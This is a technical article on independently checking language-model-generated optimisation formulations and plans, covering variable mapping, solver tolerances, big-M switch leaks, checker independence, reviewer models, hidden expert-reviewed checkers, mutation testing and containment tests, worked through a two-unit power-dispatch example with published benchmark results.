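The swap also becomes harmless if the units receive the translated values that passed the check, never the raw output. Unit A would then run at 20 and unit B at 80, which is expensive but satisfies every invariant.

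Different formulations of the same problem can have completely different variables. A schedule might have one variable for the start hour of each job, or a yes/no variable for every combination of job and hour. In their benchmark of 164 problems, Michailidis and colleagues avoid comparing variables by telling the language model which quantities to print and under which names, then grading the printed solution.

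An operator can require the code to print "unit_A_MW" and "unit_B_MW", whatever variables it uses internally. The language model writes the printing code too, so that code is untrusted, but this does no harm as long as the operator checks the printed values and acts on those same values.

Letting a language model work out the mapping afterwards is riskier. *SOVER* (2026), a system for testing whether two formulations are equivalent, uses a language model to match their variables. The first attempt can be ambiguous or match several variables to one, so SOVER runs a second pass to remove such matches unless there is an explicit rule for combining them. Several variables can legitimately represent one quantity. If unit A's first 50 megawatts are priced differently from the rest, the formulation may split its output of 70 megawatts into 50 and 20. The mapping has to add the two, and a program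 that keeps only the last value will report 20.

Unit errors are easy to detect only when they make the numbers too large. If the solver returns kilowatts and the checker reads them as megawatts, unit A appears to produce 90,000 MW and fails its rating. If the solver returns gigawatts, the plan becomes a = 0.09, b = 0.01, which satisfies both ratings and the emissions cap and fails only the demand rule. An invariant set with only upper limits would accept any plan whose numbers were too small.

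Indices cause similar trouble when one program numbers the hours from 0 to 23 and another from 1 to 24. If unit B is out for maintenance in one hour, a checker that is off by one may read zero output for that hour even though the plan runs the unit then. Identifying hours by date and clock time is safer than using their positions in a list.

### Variables the operator never defined

Formulations often contain auxiliary variables that help the solver but don't correspond to any of the operator's quantities. For example, a language model might write the emissions cap as 0.9a + 0.4b ≤ 75 + s, where s is an allowance for exceeding it. The solver could return a = 90, b = 10, s = 10, which satisfies this constraint. The checker ignores s and tests a and b against the real cap, so it rejects the plan.

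Ignoring the auxiliary variables is harder when an invariant depends on a quantity the plan doesn't state. If that quantity follows from a and b, the checker can calculate it. If several values are possible, as when goods can take different routes between the same warehouses and customers, the checker has to find out whether at least one choice of routes satisfies the rules.

In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) use a method that would work here. Their agent rewrites a correct model to run faster. To test a rewritten model, they fix the original model's output variables at the values in the rewritten model's solution, then have a solver look for values for the remaining variables. If the solver finds some, the solution satisfies the original constraints. Across 1,500 test comparisons on 15 problems, no rewritten model chosen by the agent returned a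 solution that violated the original constraints.

The method needs an original model that the operator trusts and a reliable mapping from the rewritten model's variables to the original's. Voboril and Szeider require each rewritten model to return the same variables in the same order, so if a model swapped two of them, their values would be assigned to the wrong variables in the original. The method also turns the check back into a search, although usually a much smaller one. The operator should add the values the solver finds to the plan so that the ordinary arithmetic check can cover them too.

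Some rules in an existing model don't belong in the check. Modellers often add symmetry-breaking constraints, which rule out equivalent plans to speed up the solver. With two identical trucks, such a constraint might require truck 1 to carry at least as much as truck 2. A checker that copied it would reject an equally good plan in which truck 2 carries more. Michailidis and colleagues had to correct some of their own reference models because of rules like this. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, expert reviewers confirmed that each checker covered exactly the hard constraints, domains and bounds, and left out penalties and rules of thumb.

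### Rules over time and uncertain outcomes

A rule that covers several hours may need data from before the plan begins. Suppose unit A can change its output by at most 30 megawatts from one hour to the next. If it is producing 30 megawatts now, a plan that keeps it at 70 for 24 hours breaks the rule in the first hour, which requires a change of 40. A checker that looked only at the plan would miss this, because the output never changes within those 24 hours. The checker also has to read the current output from the operator's measurements. For a monthly emissions cap, it would need the month's emissions so far.

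When quantities are uncertain, whether a plan works depends on what happens later and on what the operator can still change. Suppose the plan sets a = 70 and b = 30 to meet demand of 100, but demand turns out to be 105. If only unit B can respond, it has to produce 35, and the plan fails because emissions rise to 0.9 × 70 + 0.4 × 35 = 77, above the limit of 75. If both units can respond, a = 66 and b = 39 meet the new demand with emissions of exactly 75. The operator therefore has to define which decisions stay fixed, and the checker may have to solve a small problem to find out whether the others can adapt.

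The usual approach is to test the plan on a list of scenarios. If the plan must work in 95 per cent of them, the checker counts the failures. When the scenarios are drawn at random, the result is only an estimate. A plan that passes 1,000 scenarios without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the scenarios come from the right distribution.

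### When the solver works on a simplified problem

Sometimes the formulation differs from the original problem on purpose. Solvers handle convex problems much more easily, and in a convex problem, any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. Suppose unit B must be off or produce between 40 and 80 megawatts. Outputs of 0 and 40 are both allowed, but 20 isn't, so the feasible region is non-convex. One way to make it convex is to allow any output from 0 to 80. The solver then returns a = 70, b = 30, and checking b = 30 against the original rule shows that the unit can't run at that level. The best valid plan is a = 60, b = 40, at 3,200.

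*LLM-OptiRA* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into a system for dividing power, time slots and frequencies among users of a wireless network. A language model writes the problem as mathematics, replaces the non-convex parts with convex approximations, and writes code to solve the result. The system then substitutes the solution into the constraints from before the approximation. If any constraint fails, it adjusts the starting values and tries again. If that doesn't help after about half of the permitted attempts, it chooses another approximation.

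Peng and colleagues tested the system on 100 problems, ten times each. With GPT-4, 96 per cent of the runs produced working code and 80 per cent gave a feasible solution. Without the step that corrects infeasible solutions, 75 per cent of the runs still produced working code, but only 18.7 per cent succeeded. Three out of four programs that ran without an error therefore gave an unacceptable solution. The language model and the problems are dated, but the gap is large enough to show that working code is poor evidence of a valid plan.

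The "original" constraints in this check are the ones the language model wrote in the first step. Substituting the solution into them catches violations caused by the approximation, but it cannot catch a constraint the language model left out, such as a power limit. A separate step prompts the language model to look for omissions, which is a weaker safeguard than checking the plan against a list the operator holds.

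### How much violation to accept

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so solvers and checkers both have to accept tiny violations. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a checker with zero tolerance would reject a plan that adds those two amounts to meet a limit of 0.3 exactly.

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 0.000001 for constraints and 0.00001 for whole numbers. *List of options*, a manual page for the open-source solver HiGHS, gives defaults of 0.0000001 for constraints and 0.000001 for mixed-integer programs. Gurobi's tolerances are absolute, meaning they don't depend on the size of the numbers in the constraint, so the choice of units matters.

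If the emissions cap of 75 is in tonnes, Gurobi's tolerance corresponds to one gram. If the language model writes the cap in millions of tonnes, the limit becomes 0.000075 and the same tolerance corresponds to one tonne, so the solver could accept emissions of 76 tonnes. According to Gurobi, the solver doesn't deliberately search for such solutions, but it may return one.

If the emissions cap is written in billions of tonnes, it has no effect. Its coefficients become 0.0000000009 and 0.0000000004, and HiGHS by default treats any coefficient of 0.000000001 or less as zero. Every plan then satisfies the constraint, and the solver returns a = 90, b = 10, even though the cap appears in the formulation with correct numbers.

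Even without such extreme units, the tolerance may not apply to the problem as written, because solvers often rescale a problem before solving it. GAMS's *HiGHS*, a guide to using that solver with the GAMS modelling software, says that one of the solver's algorithms applies the tolerances only to the rescaled problem. Gurobi's manual shows how large the resulting violation can be by randomly changing the units of the variables in a test problem with 975 constraints. When the units changed by factors of up to ten million, Gurobi still reported the same optimal value, but warned that the solution violated the unscaled problem by 839,220. With somewhat larger changes, it reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded.

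The checker should have its own tolerances, in the operator's units, rather than take them from the solver settings, which the language model's code can change. HiGHS accepts any feasibility tolerance from 10⁻¹⁰ to infinity, so a single line of code could make it treat a limit exceeded by 10 as satisfied.

An absolute tolerance suits the emissions cap, where the operator can decide that a gram doesn't matter. It works badly for very large limits. For a budget of 10 billion, a tolerance of 0.000001 is finer than standard floating-point numbers can represent at that size, so the checker would reject good plans because of rounding. *FrontierOR* lists overly tight tolerances among the errors its developers found in their own checkers.

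A relative tolerance, which is a fraction of the limit, avoids this. But it is zero when the limit is zero, as in b ≥ 0, and it can also be too large, since one part in a million of that budget is 10,000. A common compromise is to accept a violation of up to t + r × |limit|, where the operator chooses the absolute part t and the relative part r for each invariant.

### How a closed switch can leak

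Tolerances can cause serious errors when a formulation uses a whole-number variable as a switch. An example is the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000z, where x is a machine's output and z is 1 if the machine is on and 0 if it is off. When z = 0 the machine can produce nothing, and when z = 1 the constraint is too loose to limit output. This is called a "big-M" constraint, after the large number M, here 1,000,000.

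The *integrality tolerance* page of IBM's CPLEX manual describes the tolerance as the amount by which a whole-number variable may differ from a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the solver accepts z = 0.00001 as zero. If z = 0 means a machine is off, and a constraint limits the machine's output to M × z with M = 1,000,000, the machine can produce 10 units while the solver treats it as off. In general, this unintended output can be as large as M times the tolerance.

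Using the leak can lower the cost, so a solver that minimises cost may use it. Suppose demand on the two units falls to 85 and switching on unit B costs 500. Unit A can't meet demand alone, because at 85 it would emit 76.5. The best plan switches on unit B and sets a = 82 and b = 3, for a total cost of 2,290.

Now suppose the language model connects output to the switch with b ≤ 1,000,000z instead of b ≤ 80z. Solvers usually begin by ignoring the whole-number requirement on z. The cheapest way to allow b = 3 is then z = 0.000003, which costs 0.0015 instead of 500. Since 0.000003 is within the tolerance of zero, the solver can accept it and report a plan that costs about 1,790 and has unit B producing 3 megawatts while switched off.

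If the formulation also contains unit B's rating, the solver may automatically replace the million with 80, which reduces the possible leak to 0.0008 megawatts. If the language model omitted the rating, the solver may have no value with which to tighten the constraint, and the leak could remain, even though the same omission did no harm to the original plan.

In its manual, Gurobi recommends making M as small as possible. It also suggests using a constraint of the form "if z = 0, then x = 0", although this can take longer to solve. On another help page, Gurobi says that reducing the tolerance often has significant drawbacks and limited success, and recommends a setting that makes the solver work harder to avoid such solutions. These remedies all change the formulation or the solver settings, which the language model may have written, so the operator still needs to check the result.

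### Rounding and checking again

As a first defence, the checker rounds every whole-number variable and evaluates all the invariants with the rounded values. In the example, z = 0.000003 becomes 0. The operator's rule b ≤ 80z then requires b to be 0, but b is 3, so the checker rejects the plan.

A plan that is rounded but not rechecked can still contradict itself. In the forum thread *The output of Gurobi's solution isn't qualified as its own input*, a user describes a machine with a maximum output of 1,000,000. The solver might return an output of 1 with the machine's switch at 0.000001. After the switch value is rounded to 0, the machine is off but still produces 1. The user considers this forgivable because 1 is so small. That may be fine for a factory's production plan, but if the switch isolates a power line while people repair it, no flow is acceptable.

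The operator can fix each switch in such a plan at 0 or 1 and solve again for the other variables, instead of discarding the plan. With unit B fixed as on, the solver returns a = 82, b = 3 at the full cost of 2,290. This new candidate plan needs the same check as any other.

Continuous values may need rounding as well, because equipment often accepts only a limited number of digits. Suppose demand is 103 and the best plan is a = 67.6 and b = 35.4, with emissions of exactly 75. If the control system accepts only whole megawatts, the units receive 68 and 35. The total is still 103, but emissions rise to 75.2. The checker should evaluate the numbers the equipment will actually receive.

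For linear rules, the checker can avoid its own rounding errors by computing with exact fractions, storing 0.9 as 9/10, for example. This is slower than floating-point arithmetic, but a check involves so little calculation that the difference rarely matters. Cheung and colleagues use exact fractions in their verification program. Many rules in wireless networks contain logarithms or square roots, which generally can't be written as exact fractions. For those rules, the checker can compute a lower and an upper bound on the rule's left side and accept the plan only if the whole range is within the limit.

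Checking the plan with exact arithmetic doesn't remove the solver's rounding errors, however. Some solvers compute with exact fractions, but most don't. If the solver returns a = 70.0000001 and b = 29.9999999, exact emissions are 75.00000005, which is above the cap. The operator can either accept a small violation or give the solver a slightly tighter limit.

To keep the solver inside the limit, the operator supplies a cap of 74.999 for the formulation, while the checker still tests against 75. The margin of 0.001 is a thousand times Gurobi's default tolerance, so ordinary rounding won't push the plan over the real cap. The best plan becomes a = 69.998, b = 30.002, and the cost rises by 0.06. With this margin, the checker can apply the emissions cap with no tolerance. If the language model writes 75 instead, at worst the checker rejects a plan for a tiny excess.

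Margins don't work for an equality, such as a rule that supply must exactly match demand, because no plan can satisfy it with room to spare. The checker has to allow some tolerance instead. If the operator's limits leave almost no room between them, even small margins can exclude every plan.

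## What makes a checker independent, and who checks it?

A checker can follow the procedure perfectly and still accept a bad plan, because its copy of the rules may contain the same mistake as the formulation. The earlier plan, a = 80, b = 20, emits 80 because the language model miscopied the cap of 75 as 80. A checker that reads the operator's 75 finds a violation of 5 and rejects the plan, but one that reads the cap from the data the language model extracted compares 80 with 80 and accepts it.

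These two checkers can have identical code, because independence depends on whether a mistake in the formulation can also affect the checker. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of optimisation agents on business problems, grades solutions on the same principle. It tests feasibility against a reference model that experts have verified, because a plan can satisfy every constraint the agent wrote and still violate the correct ones.

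### What the checker and the formulation can share

The table shows six things a checker can wrongly share with the formulation, and how the emissions cap could get lost through each.

| Shared | How a mistake gets past the checker |
|---|---|
| Author | The language model takes the cap for a mere target and leaves it out of both the formulation and the checking code. |
| Prompt | The fuel supplier's bulletin, with its false line about the cap, is in the prompt for both. |
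| Problem summary | An earlier step condenses the operator's documents into a list of rules and drops the cap. Both programs follow the list. |
| Data | Both programs load a file that gives the cap as 80. |
| Code | Both programs call the same emissions function, which counts only unit A. The solver returns a = 83.3, b = 16.7, and the function gives 75 instead of 81.7. |
| Write access | The generated code can edit the operator's files, and it raises the cap to 85. |

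A mistake in data or code that the formulation and the checker share always affects both. When the same language model writes the two separately, a mistake gets through only if the model makes it twice, and how often that happens is hard to predict. Suppose the model omits the cap from 5 per cent of its formulations and 5 per cent of its checking programs. Both would lack the cap in one case in 400 if the errors were independent, but in one case in 20 if the same misreading caused both.

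Of the threats to a checker's independence, write access by the generated code is the easiest to prevent. The checker can run as a separate program, under an account whose files the generated code can't change, and receive only the values of the variables. If both run in the same Python session, the generated code could replace the checker's functions or overwrite its verdict, even by accident.

### Checking code written for each problem

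Some systems have a language model write a new checking program for every problem. *OptimAI* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several language-model roles. A formulator writes the mathematics, a planner proposes ways to solve it, a coder writes the program, and a critic helps debug it. Once a program runs, a verifier writes another Python program that tests the result and returns either "correct" or a list of the variables that break a constraint.

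The verifier's prompt contains the problem description, the extracted model, the chosen strategy, the solver code and the result. The verifier's task is to write code that implements all constraints from both the model and the problem. If the description gives the emissions cap as 75 and the formulation gives it as 80, the verifier might detect the conflict, or it might copy the 80 from the solver code. If the description never mentions emissions, the verifier has no information about the cap.

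The results don't show how much the verifier helps, because Thind and colleagues tested the system without the formulator, the planner or the critic, but not without the verifier. With DeepSeek-R1 in every role, the system correctly solved 82.3 per cent of the 605 benchmark problems, although more than 99 per cent of the generated code ran without an error. So for roughly one problem in six, the code ran but the answer was wrong. Some of those answers may have satisfied every constraint but missed the optimum.

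The system also keeps debugging until the verifier accepts a result or the attempts run out, which gives wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose each attempt is right 20 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. After a single attempt, 8 per cent of problems have a wrong answer marked "correct". If the system retries until an answer passes, the figure rises to 29 per cent.

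Using a different language model for the verifier might reduce shared mistakes. Thind and colleagues tried mixing models, though they varied the planner and not the verifier. Llama 3.3 70B alone solved 59 per cent of the problems and Gemma 2 27B alone solved 54 per cent. With Gemma as the planner and Llama in the other roles, accuracy rose to 77 per cent. But with DeepSeek-R1 14B as the planner and Gemma in the other roles, accuracy was only 41 per cent, worse than either model alone.

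A different model also doesn't help if both models receive the same faulty summary or data.

### A second model as reviewer

*Opt-Verifier* describes a system in which language models review the formulation and the solution without writing checking code. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises the description at three levels: the general type of problem, the variant, and the specific constraints.
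2. Another call to the model writes the formulation from the description and the summary.
3. A reviewer translates the formulation back into a summary, and another compares this with the original summary.
4. After the solver has run, a reviewer explains the solution in words, and another judges whether it makes sense for the problem described.
5. If either review finds a fault, a final step rewrites the formulation using the reviewers' comments.

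The paper's main example is a network of nine reservoirs, and the aim is to move as much water as possible from one end to the other. The description gives the capacity of each canal but doesn't mention flow conservation, the rule that water entering an intermediate reservoir must also leave it. A formulation without that rule lets every canal run full. The structure review can catch the omission because the rule is part of the standard version of this problem, and the solution review can catch it because the inflows and outflows don't match.

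The system solved 64.3 per cent of the problems in five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, while the same model with a plain prompt solved 32.7 per cent. Part of the gain comes from the summary, which also helps the model write the formulation. Accuracy on IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, was 45 per cent with both reviews, 41 per cent without the solution review and 29 per cent without the structure review.

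To test the reviewers directly, the researchers took 30 correct formulations and made nine faulty versions of each by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. They report a precision of 83 to 93 per cent, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have a precision of 90 per cent, because nine out of ten formulations in the test were faulty. The researchers also gave the structure reviewer a correct, human-made summary to compare with each formulation. In normal use, it compares the formulation with the summary that helped produce it, so if the summary lacks the emissions cap, both will lack it.

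A test on real mistakes by language models is more informative. Recall here is the share of the mistakes that each review found.

| Type of error | Recall, structure review | Recall, solution review |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Constraint | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Objective | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Parameter (wrong number) | not tested | 0.72 |

Constraint errors matter most to an operator, and the structure review misses a third of them. If the two reviews failed independently, only about 7 per cent of constraint errors would get past both. Their failures are probably not independent, because both reviews rely on the same language model and the same description. The structure review is designed to ignore numerical values, so it can't distinguish a cap of 80 from a cap of 75. To catch that error, the solution review would have to calculate the emissions of a = 80, b = 20 and compare them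 with the 75 in the description, and it misses 28 per cent of wrong numbers.

For large problems, the solution review uses a small made-up data set, such as 10 warehouses and 20 customers. In one example, closed warehouses were still serving customers, which exposed a missing link between two decisions. But a made-up data set can also hide an omission. If demand on the two units were set to 40, unit A would supply all of it and emit only 36, so the missing emissions cap would make no difference.

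A common objection to reviews like these is that the reviewer inherits the blind spots of the model that wrote the formulation. *Opt-Verifier* makes this charge against two other systems, OptiMind and AlphaOpt. It argues that both systems leave the model to find errors by its own reasoning, so the model may simply approve its own mistakes, a pattern the paper calls a "self-justification loop". The evidence it offers in reply is that adding its two reviews improves both systems:

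| Benchmark | AlphaOpt | With the reviews | OptiMind | With the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 90.3% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Mamo ComplexLP | 62.6% | 68.7% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| IndustryOR | 38.0% | 44.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| OptMATH | 31.9% | 34.3% | 33.7% | 34.9% |

The gains are between 1.2 and 6.1 percentage points, so the reviews find errors the other systems miss. That only partly answers the objection, because the reviewers are language models too and more than half of the IndustryOR answers remain wrong. The benchmarks don't measure how many of the remaining errors the reviewers had approved.

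*Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (Lyu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit of similar size. The paper's system maps each rule in the description to a template and turns the template into constraints. A checking agent then looks for rules missing from the mathematics. On 50 problems with complicated operating rules, accuracy was 47.2 per cent with this agent and 41.6 per cent without it.

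They also prove that any plan the formulation allows will satisfy all the original rules. But the proof assumes that each template means the same as the rule it represents and that the constraints express the template correctly. An operator needs a checker because these assumptions can fail.

### Checkers that the model never sees

*FrontierOR* provides the best example of a checker built from the source definition and hidden from the model under test. Its 180 tasks come from published papers on problems such as routing, scheduling and choosing sites for facilities. The language model receives a plain-language description of the problem and the input and output formats, and has to write a program that solves it. The model cannot see the mathematical formulation, the test data, the reference solutions or the checker. Its program runs in a closed environment with no network access.

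A language model wrote the first versions of the checkers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, extracted a description and a formulation from each paper, then used the formulation to write a program for Gurobi and a separate checker. Because the solver program and the checker shared an author and a source, the developers needed other ways to find mistakes.

They first ran every checker on every solution from the Gurobi programs. When a checker reported a violation, they looked for the fault and repaired it. Some faults were in the checkers, which had wrong constraints, overly tight tolerances, or code that misread the solver's output. Others were in the solver programs, which had missing constraints, wrong terms in the objective, or badly scaled numbers.

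Cross-runs like these find only some of the possible mistakes, as the two-unit example shows:

| Emissions cap in the solver program? | Emissions cap in the checker? | Solver's plan | Checker's verdict | Does the cross-run reveal a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a = 70, b = 30 | accept | no fault to find |
| no | yes | a = 90, b = 10 | reject | yes |
| yes | no | a = 70, b = 30 | accept | no |
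| no | no | a = 90, b = 10 | accept | no |

A checker that accepted every plan would pass all of its cross-runs. Such a check is called vacuous because it can never fail. For example, a program might apply the emissions cap to each hour in a list. If the list is empty because its file didn't load, the program makes no comparisons and reports no violations.

The cross-runs missed some errors, which people had to find. Over three weeks, 15 PhD researchers compared each task's formulation, description, solver program and checker with the original paper. Each reviewed about 12 tasks, mostly in their own field. They found vacuous and incomplete checks, wrong symbols and indices in the formulations, unclear descriptions, and solver programs that dropped constraints or made unauthorised simplifications.

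Tasks needed two to three rounds of repair on average before they passed all four parts of the review. The paper doesn't count faulty checkers separately, but this much repair is a good reason to review a drafted checker before using it. The review is practical because it happens once per task, and the same checker can then test any number of plans. A system that generates new checking code for each problem would need a new review each time.

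The finished checkers showed that programs often ran without giving valid plans. Claude Fable 5, the best of 12 language models released up to August 2026, wrote programs that ran on 99 per cent of the tasks but returned a feasible plan within the time limit on only 69 per cent of the large test cases. The weakest model's figures were 81 and 9 per cent. Missing or wrong constraints were among the most common causes of failure.

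The checkers are still not fully independent of the models tested, because a Claude model drafted them. The two Claude models under test came first and second on feasible plans, though this may simply mean that they are better at the task. To test whether the wording of the descriptions favoured Claude, the developers had OpenAI's Codex rewrite them for 20 tasks. The share of feasible plans from Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 73 to 74 per cent. The developers kept the same checkers, so this test can't show whether Claude's programs and the checkers misread any rules in the same way. The expert review is the main protection against such shared misreadings.

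The developers also let three systems see the checker's messages and revise their programs, using feedback from one data set for each of 50 hard tasks. The best system ended with feasible plans on all 50 data sets and on 96 per cent of 200 others it hadn't seen. The share of its plans within 1 per cent of the reference fell from 98 per cent on the data sets it had seen to 80 per cent on the others. The operator therefore needs to check each new plan, even if the program's earlier plans passed.

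The three designs depend on different sources and would treat the emissions cap differently:

| | Generated checking code | Reviewing model | Hidden checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules come from | description, extracted model and solver code | description and a summary of it | source definition |
| Who reviews the check | nobody | nobody | experts, once |
| Formulation has a cap of 80 | may copy the 80 | may miss the difference | rejects the plan |
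| Description omits the cap | accepts the plan | probably accepts the plan | rejects the plan |

The operator's invariants are the source definition for the checker. A language model may draft the checker from them, as long as people then compare the draft with the invariants, test it, and make sure the code that produces the plans cannot access it.

### Testing the checker

Most of this testing involves running the checker on plans whose correct verdict is known. It must accept good plans, including ones exactly on a limit, such as a = 70, b = 30. This reveals tolerances that are too tight and limits that are too strict. It must also reject bad plans, and each rule should have a test plan that breaks only that rule.

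A plan used to test the checker should break only one rule. The plan a = 95, b = 5 exceeds both unit A's rating and the emissions cap, so a checker that had lost the rating would still reject it because of the cap, and nobody would notice the missing rule.

With the operator's current data, no plan can break unit A's rating alone, because the emissions cap already keeps unit A below 83.4 megawatts. The tests therefore need some data of their own:

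| Test data | Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Current | a = 70, b = 30 | accept |
| Current | a = 60, b = 30 | demand short by 10 |
| Current | a = 80, b = 20 | emissions cap exceeded by 5 |
| Current | a = 15, b = 85 | unit B's rating exceeded by 5 |
| Cap raised to 100 | a = 95, b = 10 | unit A's rating exceeded by 5 |
| Demand lowered to 50 | a = −5, b = 60 | a below zero by 5 |
| Demand lowered to 50 | a = 60, b = −5 | b below zero by 5 |

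The tests should compare the size of each violation as well as the verdict. Suppose the checker uses 0.3 instead of 0.4 as unit B's emissions coefficient. It still rejects a = 80, b = 20, but it reports a violation of 3 instead of 5. Someone should work out the expected results by hand from the operator's original documents. If the language model that drafted the checker also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

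The operator can also test the tests by making copies of the checker and putting one deliberate fault in each, such as a deleted rule, a reversed inequality or a wrong number. Programmers call this mutation testing. At least one test should fail for each copy, and if none does, the tests don't catch that fault.

For example, one copy might have a rating of 900 for unit A instead of 90. Every test with the current data would give the expected result, and only the test with the raised cap would reveal the fault. Another copy might accept emissions up to 1 above the cap. All seven tests in the table would miss this, because the smallest violation in them is 5. The operator would have to add a test with a plan just over the cap, such as a = 70.1, b = 29.9, which emits 75.05.

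The checker should also report how many comparisons it made. For the two units this is six, or 144 for a plan over 24 hours. If the number is lower, some checks didn't run.

Past plans make good tests too. If the checker rejects a plan that the operator ran last month without trouble, either the checker is wrong or the staff don't treat one of the written rules as firm. If it accepts a plan that caused an incident, the invariants may be missing a rule. The operator should repeat all these tests after any change to the checker, the invariants or the data format. The same plans can also help test a formulation.

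### Rules nobody wrote down

A checker can pass every test and still accept a plan that an experienced employee would refuse. Suppose the staff never run unit A above 65 megawatts because it vibrates badly, but nobody has added this limit to the invariant set. The plan a = 70, b = 30 satisfies every invariant, so the checker accepts it.

Language models can recover some unwritten rules, mainly those common to a type of problem. In the reservoir example, the model identified a standard flow problem and then recovered the rule that water doesn't disappear between canals. Lyu and colleagues' system also infers rules that the description only implies. But no textbook covers the vibration in this particular unit, so a language model is very unlikely to suggest a limit of 65.

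Rules like this often come up only in conversation. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a factory manager says that a production line can process up to 500 metres of film per shift, then adds, almost as an afterthought, that the inspection team can handle only 200 metres. If the manager had forgotten to mention the second limit, neither the formulation nor the checker would have contained it.

A language model can still propose rules for the operator to consider. It shouldn't add them to the invariant set itself, because that would give it control over the check. If the operator confirms the limit on unit A, the invariant becomes a ≤ 65. The best plan is then a = 65 and b = 35, which costs 3,050 instead of 2,900.

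Some knowledge is too vague to check a plan against. For example, "Go easy on unit A in hot weather" gives no temperature or limit. The operator first has to choose both, and decide which thermometer to read. Until then, somebody who knows the unit has to look at the plan on hot days.

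## Can a missing constraint be found before it produces a bad plan?

Checking a plan reveals a missing constraint only when the plan breaks it. The formulation that lacks unit B's rating, b ≤ 80, still returns the right plan today. But if unit A's cost rises from 20 to 60 per megawatt, unit B becomes cheaper and the solver returns a = 0, b = 100. The checker rejects this plan, so nobody overloads unit B, but the operator can't get the good plan (a = 20, b = 80) until somebody repairs the formulation.

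Finding a missing constraint early matters more the longer the formulation stays in use. If the language model writes a new formulation for every plan, a missing constraint does no harm when the plan happens to satisfy it. Leaving out a constraint only adds to the plans the optimiser can choose from, so if the cheapest of them satisfies every invariant, it is also the cheapest plan that does. An operator who runs the same formulation every day with new prices and limits can't count on every plan satisfying the missing constraint, and has good reason to test the formulation itself.

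### The containment test

The operator wants to know whether the formulation permits any plan that breaks an invariant. A solver can answer this, one invariant at a time:

1. Discard the formulation's objective and keep all its constraints.
2. Find the largest value that the invariant's left-hand side can take under those constraints. For a "≥" rule, find the smallest value, and for an equality, find both.
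3. Compare the result with the operator's limit.

If the result is within the limit, no plan that the formulation permits can break the invariant. If it isn't, the solver has produced a plan that breaks it, which helps whoever has to repair the formulation. This containment test checks whether the formulation's feasible region lies entirely inside the operator's.

| Invariant | Value to find | Correct formulation | Emissions cap omitted | Rating of unit B omitted |
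|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b ≥ 100 | lowest total output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a ≤ 90 | highest a | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| b ≤ 80 | highest b | 80 | 80 | 187.5 (fails) |
| 0.9a + 0.4b ≤ 75 | highest emissions | 75 | 113 (fails) | 75 |
| a ≥ 0 | lowest a | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| b ≥ 0 | lowest b | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Without the emissions cap, both units can run at their full ratings, which gives emissions of 0.9 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 113. Without unit B's rating, unit A can stay off while unit B produces 187.5 megawatts, where it reaches the cap on its own.

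The test also catches a cap that the language model has softened into a penalty. Removing the objective removes the penalty, so the highest emissions are again 113. A cap written in billions of tonnes, whose coefficients HiGHS treats as zero, also fails if the operator runs the test with the same solver.

A formulation with no feasible plans would pass this check because it has no plan that could break an invariant. Miscopying the cap as 7.5, for example, would rule out every plan. The operator should first confirm that the formulation permits at least one plan.

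The test needs the operator's limits as a reference. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove that tests without a reference can't detect a constraint that never binds on the test data. Like the plan check, the test also needs the mapping from the formulation's variables to the operator's quantities.

### What a pass proves, and what it costs

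For a linear program, a pass covers every plan the formulation permits, at any prices, because the test ignores the objective. It doesn't cover changes to the limits. In the correct formulation, the highest possible value of a is 70, below unit A's rating of 90. If the language model had left out that rating, every number in the "correct formulation" column would be the same and the test would pass. That result is right for today's data, because the other rules keep unit A at 70 or below. But if the operator raises the emissions cap to 100, the formulation without the rating lets unit A reach 111.1 megawatts, and the test fails. The operator should therefore repeat the test after changing any limit or coefficient, but needn't repeat it after a price change.

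A pass also comes with a short proof, in this case that a can't exceed 70. Doubling the emissions cap gives 1.8a + 0.8b ≤ 150, and multiplying the demand rule by 0.8 gives 0.8a + 0.8b ≥ 80. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a ≤ 70. As long as the feasible region isn't empty, Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for any linear rule that follows from other linear rules. Once a solver has found the multipliers, checking them takes only arithmetic.

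*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) describes the closest published version of the containment test, which uses these multipliers. The system compares a language model's formulation with a reference. For each constraint, it looks for either a set of multipliers or a plan that breaks the constraint, and a separate program then uses exact arithmetic to verify whichever it finds. Zhu and Xu tested three language models on 173 problems, each worded in two ways, for 346 attempts per model.

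| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a formulation the system could read | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| System found a variable mapping | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| System reached a verdict on whether the feasible regions match | 114 | 45 | 87 |
| Ran, but provably differs from the reference in some respect | 49 | 35 | 25 |

The last row counts differences in the objective as well as the constraints, and some may be harmless, such as a cost in cents instead of dollars. The third row is more worrying for an operator, because even when the system had a mapping, it could compare the feasible regions in only 35 to 53 per cent of cases. This is partly because it had to guess the mapping. To declare two regions different, it must rule out every possible mapping, and it can list them all only for problems with at most seven variables and no yes/no variables. An operator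 who fixes the variable names in advance has only one mapping to test, and would probably get a result more often.

The other reason is computing time, because the containment test solves a separate optimisation problem for each invariant. The two units require six small linear programs, or 144 for a plan over 24 hours. Solvers handle linear programs of that size very quickly, and the operator can skip any invariant that appears word for word in the formulation. A model with a million invariants and few exact matches would take much longer.

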